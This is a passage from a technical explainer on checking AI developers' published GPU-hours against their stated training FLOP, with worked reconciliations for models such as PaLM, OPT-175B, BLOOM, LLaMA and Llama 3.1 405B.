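# Checking AI developers' published GPU-hours against their published training FLOP

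## What developers publish, and how one figure checks another

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it as a rough measure of the size of a training effort. Operation counts also serve as a proxy for a model's capabilities and have become part of European and American AI regulation (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). People outside a company can rarely observe training compute, so they rely on what the developer chooses to publish, usually in a technical report or release notes. Some developers state the number of operations, others state the hours of chip time, and a few state both. Many state neither. In *Please Report Your Compute*, the research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of such figures, has asked for consistent reporting.

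When a developer publishes both GPU-hours and training FLOP, readers can use each figure to check the other, because a chip can do only so much arithmetic in an hour. Reconciling them means working out whether the two figures could describe the same training, and explaining the gap if they seem not to.

### Operations, hours and peak rates

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training a large language model takes 10^24 FLOP or more. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Chips commonly do a multiplication and an addition in one instruction, and some software counts the pair as a single operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, as chip makers' data sheets do, so mixing the conventions causes a factor-of-two error. Older papers often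 use the petaFLOP/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

Most AI training runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU-hour is one GPU allocated to a job for one hour, whether or not it is computing. If a developer reserves 1,000 GPUs for ten hours and a crash leaves them idle for three of those hours, the total is still 10,000 GPU-hours.

A chip's peak rate is the FLOP/s on its data sheet for a given number format. For 16-bit numbers, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists 312 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's A100 and 989.4 trillion for its successor, the H100. Shorter numbers need less data movement and simpler circuits, and the peak rate of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100, is twice as high in FP8, an 8-bit format, as in BF16, a 16-bit one. Few runs described as FP8 use it throughout,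 so no single peak rate fits them exactly. In the training software described in *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025), for example, the main matrix multiplications use FP8, but several other steps, including summing gradients, stay in BF16.

No real program reaches the peak either. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports a test in which single chips only multiplied large matrices, which is about the easiest work for them. The best result on an A100 was 280 trillion FLOP/s, or 90 percent of the data-sheet figure. On one of the AMD processors in the Frontier supercomputer, the best result was 125 trillion out of 191.5 trillion, or 65 percent.

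### Counting operations: the 6ND rule

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training, then the training takes roughly

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Two of the six FLOP come from the forward pass, in which the model processes a token and makes a prediction. Each parameter is an entry in a matrix and is used once per token. The chip multiplies an incoming value by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP per token.

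The other four FLOP per parameter come from the backward pass, in which the training program works out how to change the parameters. Working back from the last layer, it calculates how the error would change with each of a layer's parameters and with each of the layer's inputs. It needs the result for the inputs to start the calculation for the preceding layer. Each of the two results takes a matrix multiplication about as large as the one in the forward pass, or 2N FLOP per token, so the backward pass takes 4N. The program updates the parameters only once per large batch of tokens, so the update adds little enough computation per token to ignore.

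The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, which also describes the main computation the rule omits. The attention layers of a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) compare each token with other tokens in the text. These comparisons multiply one intermediate result by another and involve no parameters, so a count based on parameters misses them. The computation they require per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because their models were wide relative to the length of the texts they processed.

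It is not always safe to drop. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* uses a formula from the paper on Google's PaLM model, in which each token costs

6N + 12 × layers × width × sequence length

A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so attention adds a fraction of sequence length ÷ (6 × width) to the 6N. For a model 8,192 units wide, the addition is 4 percent with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 17 percent with 8,192 tokens. With 131,072 tokens, attention takes more than two and a half times as much computation as everything the 6ND rule counts. (The attention term in Kaplan and colleagues' paper is half as large, which matches counting only the tokens that come before each token.) A developer may introduce very long texts only late in training. Reflection AI's Beam, for example, gained its capacity to take in a million tokens during a two-stage phase after pretraining,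 according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

The FLOP estimate also depends on which parameters are counted. The embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, holds parameters but requires only a lookup. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces part of a well-known disagreement between two studies to whether embeddings are counted in N. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them, and the later Chinchilla study included them. The choice hardly matters for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

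A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, N must be the number of active parameters, the ones a given token passes through. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters in total, of which 23.4 billion are active, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total instead would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twenty times too much.

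### From GPU-hours to operations

One can also start from the hardware:

training FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak rate × utilization

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds, and utilization is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieved. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) credits Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez with introducing both routes in a 2018 OpenAI article, *AI and Compute*. The usual reference is a 2022 Epoch AI guide by Sevilla and others. One of its examples is Image GPT, an image model for which OpenAI disclosed only that training took "roughly 2500 V100-days", or 60,000 GPU-hours. The V100 has a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. OpenAI had stated neither the number format nor the utilization, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit training at 30 percent utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

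Utilization falls well short of 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory or for each other. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) calculate exactly how much time one kind of waiting takes. If a model is too large for one chip, engineers can give each chip a few layers and pass the data along as on an assembly line. The later chips are idle at the start of every batch, until data reaches them. They are idle again at the end, because the backward pass runs from the last layers to the first and they finish before the others. With p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the ideal computing time, or 22 percent for 8 stages and 32 pieces. After extensive tuning, the team got 163 trillion FLOP/s from each of 3,072 A100s, 52 percent of peak. They also found that a poor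 combination of ways to split the model could halve the speed.

Outside estimators therefore have to assume a utilization rate. Epoch AI's guide suggested 30 percent for large language models, and its current rules, in *Estimation*, give 30 to 50 percent as typical for large distributed runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40 percent. Smaller setups vary more. Schultheis and Alistarh report rates from 29 percent on a professional graphics card to 70 percent on a cheap gaming card. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever it knows the architecture and the amount of data. For a few models where it could use both methods, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

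### Implied utilization

A developer that publishes both FLOP and GPU-hours, or gives enough detail for the 6ND rule, removes the need to guess. One can turn the formula round and solve for the utilization:

implied utilization = training FLOP ÷ (GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak rate)

The result is an estimate of model FLOP utilization (MFU), the standard measure of training efficiency. MFU is the number of operations per second that the model's calculations require, divided by the hardware's peak rate. A company's engineers compute it from the tokens processed per second during the run, while an outsider can estimate the average from the published totals.

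Suppose a developer announces a model with 100 billion parameters, all active, and says that it trained on 10 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose also that the chips have a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a little above an H100 in BF16. One GPU-hour then holds at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and the implied utilization depends on the hours that the developer declares:

| Declared GPU-hours | FLOP at peak rate | Implied utilization | Reading |
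|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.6 × 10^24 | 167% | Impossible: a figure is wrong or covers something else |
| 2 million | 7.2 × 10^24 | 83% | Far above what large clusters achieve |
| 4 million | 1.44 × 10^25 | 42% | Ordinary |
| 12 million | 4.32 × 10^25 | 14% | Inefficient, or the hours include other work |

Such a percentage depends on the peak rate used to calculate it. If the developer trained in FP8, dividing by the FP8 peak instead of the BF16 peak lowers an ordinary 42 percent to 21 percent, even though the chips did the same work. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training systems, always divides by the BF16 peak. The choice matters in practice for DeepSeek-V3, which used FP8.

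An MFU measured while a run is going smoothly will be higher than the average over the whole run. Total GPU-hours include the periods when the run goes badly, so the average is the MFU to use when checking them.

### What agreement is worth

The check is much better at catching a developer who understates GPU-hours than one who overstates them. An implied utilization above 100 percent means that at least one of the two figures is wrong, and 80 percent on a cluster of thousands of chips is nearly as strong evidence of an error. Any low utilization is possible, because a team can always waste chip time.

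The check can't detect errors that leave the implied utilization within the plausible range. For the invented model, any declaration from 3.3 to 5.6 million GPU-hours implies utilization between 30 and 50 percent. If the true number were 5.5 million and the developer declared 3.5 million, no outsider could tell from the arithmetic. A published MFU narrows the range of GPU-hours that would fit, but it isn't independent evidence because it comes from the same company.

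The developer also supplies both inputs to the FLOP figure, the parameter count and the number of training tokens. If it releases the model's weights, anyone can download them and count the parameters, but the weights don't reveal the number of tokens or the GPU-hours. Comparing the published figures also can't detect an error that changes tokens and hours by the same proportion. Suppose the invented developer had really used 15 trillion tokens and 6 million GPU-hours, and reduced both by a third for publication. It would report 10 trillion tokens and 4 million GPU-hours, and the implied utilization would still be 42 percent.

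An outside estimate of a model's training FLOP can check the developer's GPU-hours only if it wasn't derived from them. If Epoch AI calculated the FLOP from those GPU-hours and an assumed utilization of 40 percent, then dividing its estimate by the peak FLOP possible in those hours just returns the assumed 40 percent. An estimate based on other information, such as the architecture and the token count, does provide a check, but it may be imprecise. Epoch AI's label "Confident" means a 90 percent interval of a factor of three either way.

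### What a meter on the chips would record

A device that counted operations on the chips would give a different total from the 6ND rule, mainly because of recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so training programs often discard some and calculate them again. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) separates model FLOP, which cover one forward and one backward pass, from hardware FLOP, which also include the repeated work. A program that repeats the whole forward pass executes 8N FLOP per token instead of 6N, a third more. The paper's selective method repeats only part of the attention calculation, which keeps the two counts close. A developer can truthfully publish either count, and the PaLM paper gave utilization on both.

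Suppose a developer declares a training run at 10^25 FLOP, but the chips execute 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP because of recomputation. That is a rather high figure, since repeating every forward pass once would add less. Under a treaty limit of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the run would be legal by the declared count but illegal by the executed count.

A meter would also separate things that GPU-hours lump together. Idle chips would show up as hours with almost no operations. Tests of half-finished models, or an unrelated job that used part of the cluster, would show up as operations that no formula for the model predicts.

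Petrie and Aarne have sketched such a meter. A secure processor beside each AI chip would keep a tally based on the chip's performance counters, the code it executes or its power draw. Chips that exchange data would also pass along their tallies, with a separate entry for each chip so that no work is counted twice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the same proposal, says the system should be able to prove that a model took less than some number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. The proposal is meant to address deliberate misreporting. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80 percent of a data center for serving users and 20 percent for training, while the entire building works on one training run. Checking the declared figures against each other cannot expose this, even if they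 agree. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose "compute accounting". A data center registers what its chips did, and inspectors verify the entries, partly by rerunning some of the work. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart expect most verification methods of this kind to need years of research and development first.

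### Final run and development compute

Most published figures cover only the final run, the training run that produced the released model. Development compute is everything else: small-scale experiments, failed runs, the generation of training data, and larger "teacher" models from which the new one learned. Epoch AI's guide recommends counting pretraining and fine-tuning of the final version but not the trial runs, because reproducing a model requires only the final version and because developers seldom report the rest. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* warns that Epoch's cost estimates likewise cover the final training runs and "nothing more".

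Some developers count more than the final training run. *Piccolo* (2026), a report on training decision models, counts about 6,300 hours on an Alibaba chip across 647 training attempts for its 27-billion-parameter model. Multiplying those hours by 3,600 seconds per hour and a reference peak of 123 trillion FLOP/s gives 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. This is an upper bound because it assumes full utilization; at 40 percent, the chips would have executed about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The total also includes exploratory attempts, so comparing it with another developer's final run would overstate Piccolo's relative compute use.

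Even Petrie and Aarne's meter would not capture all development compute. It counts compute by following data from chip to chip, and they concede that it may miss work whose results a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic training text.

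## 2020 to 2023: the first papers to give operations and hardware time

OpenAI published a FLOP figure for GPT-3 in 2020, but no hardware time. In an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues listed 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, for the largest version. They also gave its 174.6 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and the factor of six FLOP per parameter per token, so readers can redo the multiplication. They reported using V100 GPUs in a cluster that Microsoft provided, but not how many or for how long.

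In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues put GPT-3's training run at 14.8 days on 10,000 V100s, or about 3.55 million GPU-hours, with each chip averaging 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, a fifth of its 16-bit peak. But the 14.8 days is OpenAI's figure for training FLOP divided by that speed and by 10,000 chips, so the GPU-hours can't be used to check that figure.

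### PaLM: two utilization figures for one run

In April 2022, Chowdhery and colleagues at Google described PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. They reported a model FLOP utilization of 46.2 percent and a hardware FLOP utilization of 57.8 percent. Both are percentages of the same peak rate, so the chips executed 57.8/46.2, or 1.25, operations for every one that the model's mathematics required.

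Repeating the entire forward pass would have raised the ratio to 1.33. PaLM's extra work was a quarter of 6N, or 1.5N, while a full forward pass takes 2N. The training program therefore recalculated about three-quarters of the forward pass, measured in operations, and kept the other results in memory. A reader who mistook the 57.8 percent for MFU and used it to calculate training FLOP from the chips' running time would overstate the total by a quarter.

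Both figures describe the speed while training was under way. The PaLM paper also reports that training used 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 of them for 336 hours, including some downtime and repeated steps. That is about 8.4 million chip-hours. The model was trained on 780 billion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP. With a peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the implied utilization is 30 percent. At a constant 46.2 percent, the same training would have taken about 5.5 million chip-hours.

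### OPT-175B: 34 days of computing in two months

Meta trained OPT-175B at the end of 2021 to match GPT-3 and published the engineers' logbook with it. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports using 992 A100s at "up to 147 TFLOP/s per GPU". Meta put the total at 4.30 × 10^23 FLOP in its notes, according to *OPT 175B*, a reference page on the run.

That total looks wrong at first. The learning-rate schedule covered 300 billion tokens, and 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is 3.15 × 10^23. The difference is almost exactly what recomputation would add:

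- With the whole forward pass repeated, 8N per token is 1.40 × 10^12 FLOP.
- Attention, for 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and sequences of 2,048 tokens, adds 2.9 × 10^10, or 3.9 × 10^10 with its own forward pass repeated.
- The sum, about 1.44 × 10^12, times 300 billion tokens is 4.3 × 10^23.

So Meta's total appears to count hardware FLOP. The 147 trillion FLOP/s probably includes recomputation too, because Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) compares it with rates published by Nvidia's Megatron-LM team, which counted recomputation. If so, the chips ran at 47 percent of peak with recomputation included, but the MFU, which excludes it, was only about 35 percent.

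Dividing the total by the speed gives an uninterrupted training time of 34 days on 992 GPUs, or 33 days on the 1,024 that the team had available. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes based on the logbook, also gives 33 days. The actual run lasted from November 5, 2021, to January 6, 2022, which is 63 days counting both end dates. Susan Zhang, one of the engineers, has given 56 days. *OPT 175B* estimates from these figures that the job was up for between 51.7 and 58.9 percent of the time, but does not explain the seven-day difference. It may come from run 11, a first full-scale attempt that the team abandoned in favor of run 12, according to the course notes.

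Hardware failures caused part of the lost time. Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replaced machines over two months, and estimate over 70 automatic restarts. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the bad ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the model, so any work since that copy was lost. Training also became unstable several times, with the error rising sharply instead of falling. The engineers then went back to an earlier copy and continued with a lower learning rate. The chips had computed the discarded steps at full speed, but neither the 6ND nor the 8ND count includes them.

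Nobody wanted the machines to stand still. The logbook put the cost of idle nodes at $2,500 an hour, about $2.40 per GPU.

OPT-175B therefore has two defensible totals of GPU-hours. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) assumed 34 days on 992 GPUs, or 809,472 GPU-hours, when they compared its energy use with that of their own models. Counting every hour from the first day to the last gives 1.33 million GPU-hours for 56 days or 1.50 million for 63. For 3.15 × 10^23 model FLOP, the short count implies 35 percent utilization and the long count 19 to 21 percent. The long count fits the term, since GPU-hours normally include idle time.

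Neither total covers the preparatory work, some of which was wasted: a bug in the code that split matrices across GPUs spoiled several early tuning runs. Zhang and colleagues estimated the carbon emissions of developing OPT-175B at 75 tons, and noted that the total was roughly twice as high "with ablations, baselines and downtime". (Ablations are experiments that change or remove one component to see what it contributes.)

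### BLOOM: a separate account for the rest of the project

BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on 384 A100s in France in 2022. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM*, by Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, separates the final run from the project's other computing, such as smaller models, test runs and evaluations. The final run took about 1.08 million GPU-hours and accounted for a little over a third of the electricity used for the project's computing.

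BLOOM trained on 366 billion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.87 × 10^23 FLOP, and the final run's hours imply 32 percent utilization. BigScience had reported reaching 156 trillion FLOP/s per GPU in its fastest configuration, half the A100's peak. If that speed included full recomputation, as OPT's seems to have done, it corresponds to an MFU of about 37 percent, and modest losses over a run of nearly four months would explain the drop to 32 percent. The study also shows how far a figure for the final run falls short of a project's total, though a volunteer collaboration training its first large model may not be typical.

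### LLaMA 65B: hours that follow from a speed

Meta's LLaMA paper of February 2023 covers four models, with 6.7 to 65.2 billion parameters. For the largest, Touvron and colleagues give the training speed, the number of GPUs, the number of tokens and the GPU-hours, so readers can calculate the training time in two ways.

Their code processed around 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100s, or 778,240 tokens per second in all. At that speed 1.4 trillion tokens take 1.80 million seconds, or 20.8 days. The number of GPUs drops out of the total:

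GPU-hours = 1.4 × 10^12 ÷ (380 × 3,600) ≈ 1,023,000

The paper's table of energy use lists 1,022,362 GPU-hours. The two figures differ by 0.1 percent, compared with more than 40 percent for OPT. One would expect a larger difference if one figure came from measured training speed and the other from the run's elapsed time.

The obvious explanation is that the authors calculated the hours from the speed. Several details support it. Multiplying 2,048 GPUs by 24 hours and by 20.8 days gives 1,022,361.6, which rounds to the published number to the last digit. The seven significant figures thus come from a duration rounded to a tenth of a day. Touvron and colleagues also reason in that direction in their text, where they state the speed and conclude that training "takes approximately 21 days". They calculated OPT's hours in the same way, from a number of GPUs and a number of days. The smaller LLaMA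 models have similarly round durations if one divides their hours by 2,048:

| Model | Tokens | Published GPU-hours | Hours on 2,048 GPUs | Tokens per second per GPU | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.0 trillion | 82,432 | 40.25 | 3,370 | 43% |
| LLaMA 13B | 1.0 trillion | 135,168 | 66 | 2,055 | 51% |
| LLaMA 33B | 1.4 trillion | 530,432 | 259 | 733 | 46% |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.4 trillion | 1,022,362 | 499.2 | 380 | 48% |

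Round numbers alone don't show that the hours were calculated, since someone reading a log might also round to the hour. Their agreement with the published speed is stronger evidence. "Around 380" could mean 375 to 385, and even at 385 the published hours would include only about six hours of lost time in three weeks. OPT's engineers had over a hundred restarts in two months on half as many GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, LLaMA 65B would have had 70 or 80 restarts. Meta's engineers may well have improved on that record, but losing six hours or less would have been remarkable, and the paper doesn't report it.

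The figures would also match if Meta had calculated the 380 by dividing all the tokens by the total running time, including the lost time. But the paper introduces 380 as the speed at which the code processes tokens, which suggests otherwise. Most likely, 1,022,362 is the number of GPU-hours an uninterrupted run would have taken. Meta probably had the GPUs allocated for longer, by an unknown amount.

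The utilization is also a less independent check on the GPU-hours than it appears. The 6ND rule gives 6 × 65.2 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.48 × 10^23 FLOP. In 1,022,362 hours, A100s at their peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s could execute 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies a utilization of 47.7 percent. A slightly higher MFU of 49.5 percent is also quoted for this model. Touvron and colleagues give no MFU where they describe their training speed, but 49.5 percent can be derived from their 380 tokens per second per GPU by rounding the model to 65 billion parameters and adding the standard attention term for sequences of 2,048 tokens. This figure agrees with the GPU-hours because both come from the same training speed.

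The last two percentage points of the MFU depend on how attention operations are counted. The standard attention term includes comparisons with later tokens, which LLaMA's code skipped. Leaving them out halves the term and lowers the MFU to about 48.5 percent.

LLaMA's 48 percent is plausible as a speed, but it would be high for 2023 as an average over three weeks on 2,048 GPUs. Its engineers had reduced recomputation by saving the results that took a lot of work to calculate, and they had the GPUs exchange data while computing. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* reports an MFU of 70.5 percent in later tests of a 13-billion-parameter model of the LLaMA design with newer attention software, compared with the 51 percent in the table. Those tests used only a few dozen GPUs and left little time for hardware failures. The researchers trained each configuration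 for ten steps, discarded the first and averaged the other nine.

### What developing the LLaMA models took

Touvron and colleagues also estimate that developing the whole family of models took 2,048 A100s "approximately 5 months" and used around 2,638 MWh. They don't itemize the estimate.

The five months and the 2,638 MWh that the paper reports don't match. Its energy formula multiplies GPU-hours by 400 watts, the A100's rated power, and by 1.1 for cooling and other data center overhead. At the resulting 0.44 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour, 2,638 MWh corresponds to 6.0 million GPU-hours, or about four months (122 days) on 2,048 GPUs. Five months would be about 7.5 million GPU-hours and nearly 3,300 MWh, a quarter more than the paper states. Even without the overhead, 2,638 MWh would power the GPUs for only 134 days. Perhaps the authors calculated with four months and wrote five, or perhaps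 not all the GPUs were in use for the whole period. The emissions estimate of 1,015 tons doesn't help determine which, because it is the 2,638 MWh multiplied by a fixed factor.

The four final runs add up to 1.77 million GPU-hours, or 36 days on 2,048 GPUs. The development total is 3.4 times as large if calculated from the reported energy use, and 4.2 times as large if calculated from the reported number of months. Either way, the final runs account for less than a third of the total, a proportion close to BLOOM's.

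It would be wrong to read the remaining 4.2 to 5.7 million GPU-hours as experiments alone. If the hours for the final runs assume uninterrupted training, then every crash and restart during those runs falls into the remainder too, together with any idle time between jobs. And a reader who compares LLaMA 65B alone with the development total gets a ratio of six or seven, because the total also covers the three smaller models. (Meta AI had written the year before that experimentation can take ten times the resources of the final run; later accounts give other ratios.)

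### Llama 2, and the disclosures side by side

Meta kept the same format for Llama 2 in July 2023. It declared 184,320 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, 368,640 for the 13-billion one and 1,720,320 for the 70-billion one. *The real cost of training Llama 2*, a blog analysis, reproduces the first two figures. All three models trained on 2 trillion tokens. The hours declared for the 13-billion model are exactly double those for the 7-billion one, although it has only 1.94 times the parameters. On 1,024 GPUs, the three runs would have lasted exactly 7.5, 15 and 70 days. The declared hours therefore also look like a number of GPUs multiplied by a rounded duration, but Meta published no training speed for Llama 2, so nobody can repeat the test that LLaMA 65B allows.

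The largest Llama 2 model's implied utilization is 43 percent, a little below LLaMA 65B's. Part of the difference arises because the 6ND rule leaves out attention, which adds about 8 percent to the Llama 2 model's FLOP. Llama 2 trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, twice as long as LLaMA's, so the rule undercounts its FLOP by more. With attention included, implied utilization is 47 percent for the Llama 2 model and 50 percent for LLaMA 65B.

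The table below calculates all model FLOP with the 6ND rule, leaving out attention. Its percentages are comparable only where the hours were counted the same way. The hours for PaLM include downtime, which the hours for LLaMA 65B probably leave out.

| Model | Training FLOP | Chip-hours | Implied utilization | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | None published by OpenAI | Cannot be calculated | No hours stated |
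| PaLM 540B (2022) | 2.53 × 10^24 | 8.4 million (TPU v4) | 30% | Final run, with downtime and repeated steps |
| OPT-175B (2022), computing time | 3.15 × 10^23 | 809,472 (A100), estimated by Touvron and colleagues | 35% | Final run without interruptions |
| OPT-175B (2022), calendar time | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.33 to 1.50 million (A100), from the dates | 19–21% | Final run with all interruptions |
| BLOOM 176B (2022) | 3.87 × 10^23 | 1.08 million (A100) | 32% | Final run; other work counted separately |
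| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 5.48 × 10^23 | 1,022,362 (A100) | 48% | Final run, probably calculated from a steady speed |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1,720,320 (A100) | 43% | Pretraining; treatment of downtime not stated |

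## 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, with FLOP, GPU-hours and utilization all published

Meta published GPU-hours for Llama 2 but no training speed. For Llama 3.1 405B, released on July 23, 2024, it published GPU-hours, training speeds and total training FLOP, the most complete disclosure of its time for a model of that size. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the FLOP and the speeds. The GPU-hours are in Meta's model card, the page of basic facts that accompanies a release. The European Open Source AI Index notes that the energy figures, like the GPU-hours, are in the card but not in the paper, and judges that Meta did not fully document the training process.

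The main inputs are:

- 405 billion parameters, all of them active
- 15.6 trillion training tokens
- 3.8 × 10^25 training FLOP
- 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s
- 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, depending on the stage, or an MFU of 38 to 43 percent in BF16

### Three operation counts for one token

The 6ND rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, which rounds to Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25. The Llama Team calls that figure its compute budget and used it to choose the model's size before training. The figure therefore probably comes from the same rule rather than from a measurement, which makes the agreement weaker evidence that it is accurate.

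At 6N, each token costs 2,430 billion FLOP. The Chinese developer DeepSeek lists 2,448 billion for the same model in a comparison table. An NVIDIA page that helps customers benchmark their clusters with the model gives 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 2,651 billion per token.

| Count | Billion FLOP per token | FLOP for 15.6 trillion tokens | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
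| 6N | 2,430 | 3.79 × 10^25 | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek's table | 2,448 | 3.82 × 10^25 | 34.8% |
| NVIDIA's benchmark page | 2,651 | 4.14 × 10^25 | 37.6% |

Most of NVIDIA's surplus comes from attention, which the 6ND rule omits. Attention adds 203 billion FLOP per token at this sequence length, twice what it would add if NVIDIA left out comparisons with later tokens. NVIDIA adds another 25 billion by assuming 16 groups of key and value matrices in each attention layer, where the Llama Team reports eight. Correcting both brings the count to about 2,524 billion FLOP per token, 4 percent above 6N.

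Without the attention term, NVIDIA's formula gives 2,448 billion, exactly DeepSeek's number. DeepSeek may have used a similar formula, or the match may be a coincidence. The difference between 2,430 and 2,448 billion is too small to matter here, but the attention term is large enough to change the estimate of how many hours the training should have taken.

### The 4.5-million-hour gap

The Llama Team lists three configurations, each processing about 16 million tokens per training step. The last column below shows how long 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken if the whole run had gone at that configuration's speed.

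| GPUs | Sequence length | FLOP/s per GPU | MFU | GPU-hours for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 trillion | 43% | 24.5 million |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 trillion | 41% | 26.3 million |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 trillion | 38% | 27.7 million |

At 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, the speed for ordinary training on the full 16,384 GPUs, the run needs 26.3 million GPU-hours. Meta declared 30.84 million, which leaves about 4.5 million hours, or 15 percent of the declared total, unexplained. Even at the slowest speed in the table, 3.1 million hours are unexplained. Running for 30.84 million H100-hours at the 16-bit peak would produce 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP, so the run averaged 34.5 percent of peak, or 341 trillion FLOP/s per GPU.

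The figure of 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU is believable. Deepak Narayanan, first author of the Megatron-LM study, gives about 405 trillion for Nemotron-4 340B, a model of similar size, on 6,144 H100s. NVIDIA's benchmark runs faster, on 2,304 GPUs. NVIDIA puts its MFU at 54 percent, which drops to about 50 percent if FLOP are counted as 6N per token. At that speed, Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens would take 21.4 million GPU-hours. But the benchmark lasts only 50 steps and uses synthetic data. Each GPU also processes three and a half times as many tokens per step as Meta's did, so it spends a smaller share of its time waiting.

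Recomputation can't explain the gap either. The team trained on 8,192-token sequences without it, so hardware FLOP should be close to model FLOP for most of the run. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta avoided recomputation by removing one layer from each end of the model, from 128 layers to 126, to even out memory use across the GPUs. On a scaled-down version, this raised training speed by 17.5 percent.

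These hours probably come from records of GPU use and include time when training was stopped. Unlike LLaMA 65B's, they don't simply follow from the published speed. The 405B figure also works out to 78.4 days on 16,384 GPUs rather than a round number, though a run that changed its number of GPUs wouldn't give a round number anyway.

### Interruptions

Training at this scale is synchronous: the GPUs exchange results at every step, so one failed GPU can force the whole job to restart. The Llama Team counted 466 interruptions in a 54-day period. Of these, 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades or changes to the configuration or the data. The other 419 came unexpectedly, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory another 72. (The paper prints the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 percent. The stated total for all GPU problems, 58.7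 percent, contains the same slip and should be 64 percent.)

Despite the interruptions, the team reports an effective training time above 90 percent, meaning the share of elapsed time that went into useful training. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and automation handled the rest. If the run lost less than a tenth of the 54 days, the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes. OPT-175B's run had three or four times as many failures per GPU-hour, and each one took up far more time.

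Interruptions alone would explain the gap only if effective training time were 85 percent. The team reports at least 90 percent. If that figure applies to the whole run, interruptions took at most 3.1 million of the 30.84 million GPU-hours, and at least 1.4 million remain unexplained. The team doesn't say whether it applies to the whole run or only to the 54 days, and the early weeks on new hardware may have gone worse.

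### Attention and long texts

The other large item is attention. The 26.3 million hours come from dividing a FLOP total that excludes attention by a speed that probably includes it, since the Llama Team takes its definition of MFU from the PaLM paper, whose formula has an attention term. If the 400 trillion FLOP/s includes attention, the FLOP total must too, which raises the expected hours by 1.1 million if each token attends only to earlier tokens, or 2.2 million if it attends to all of them.

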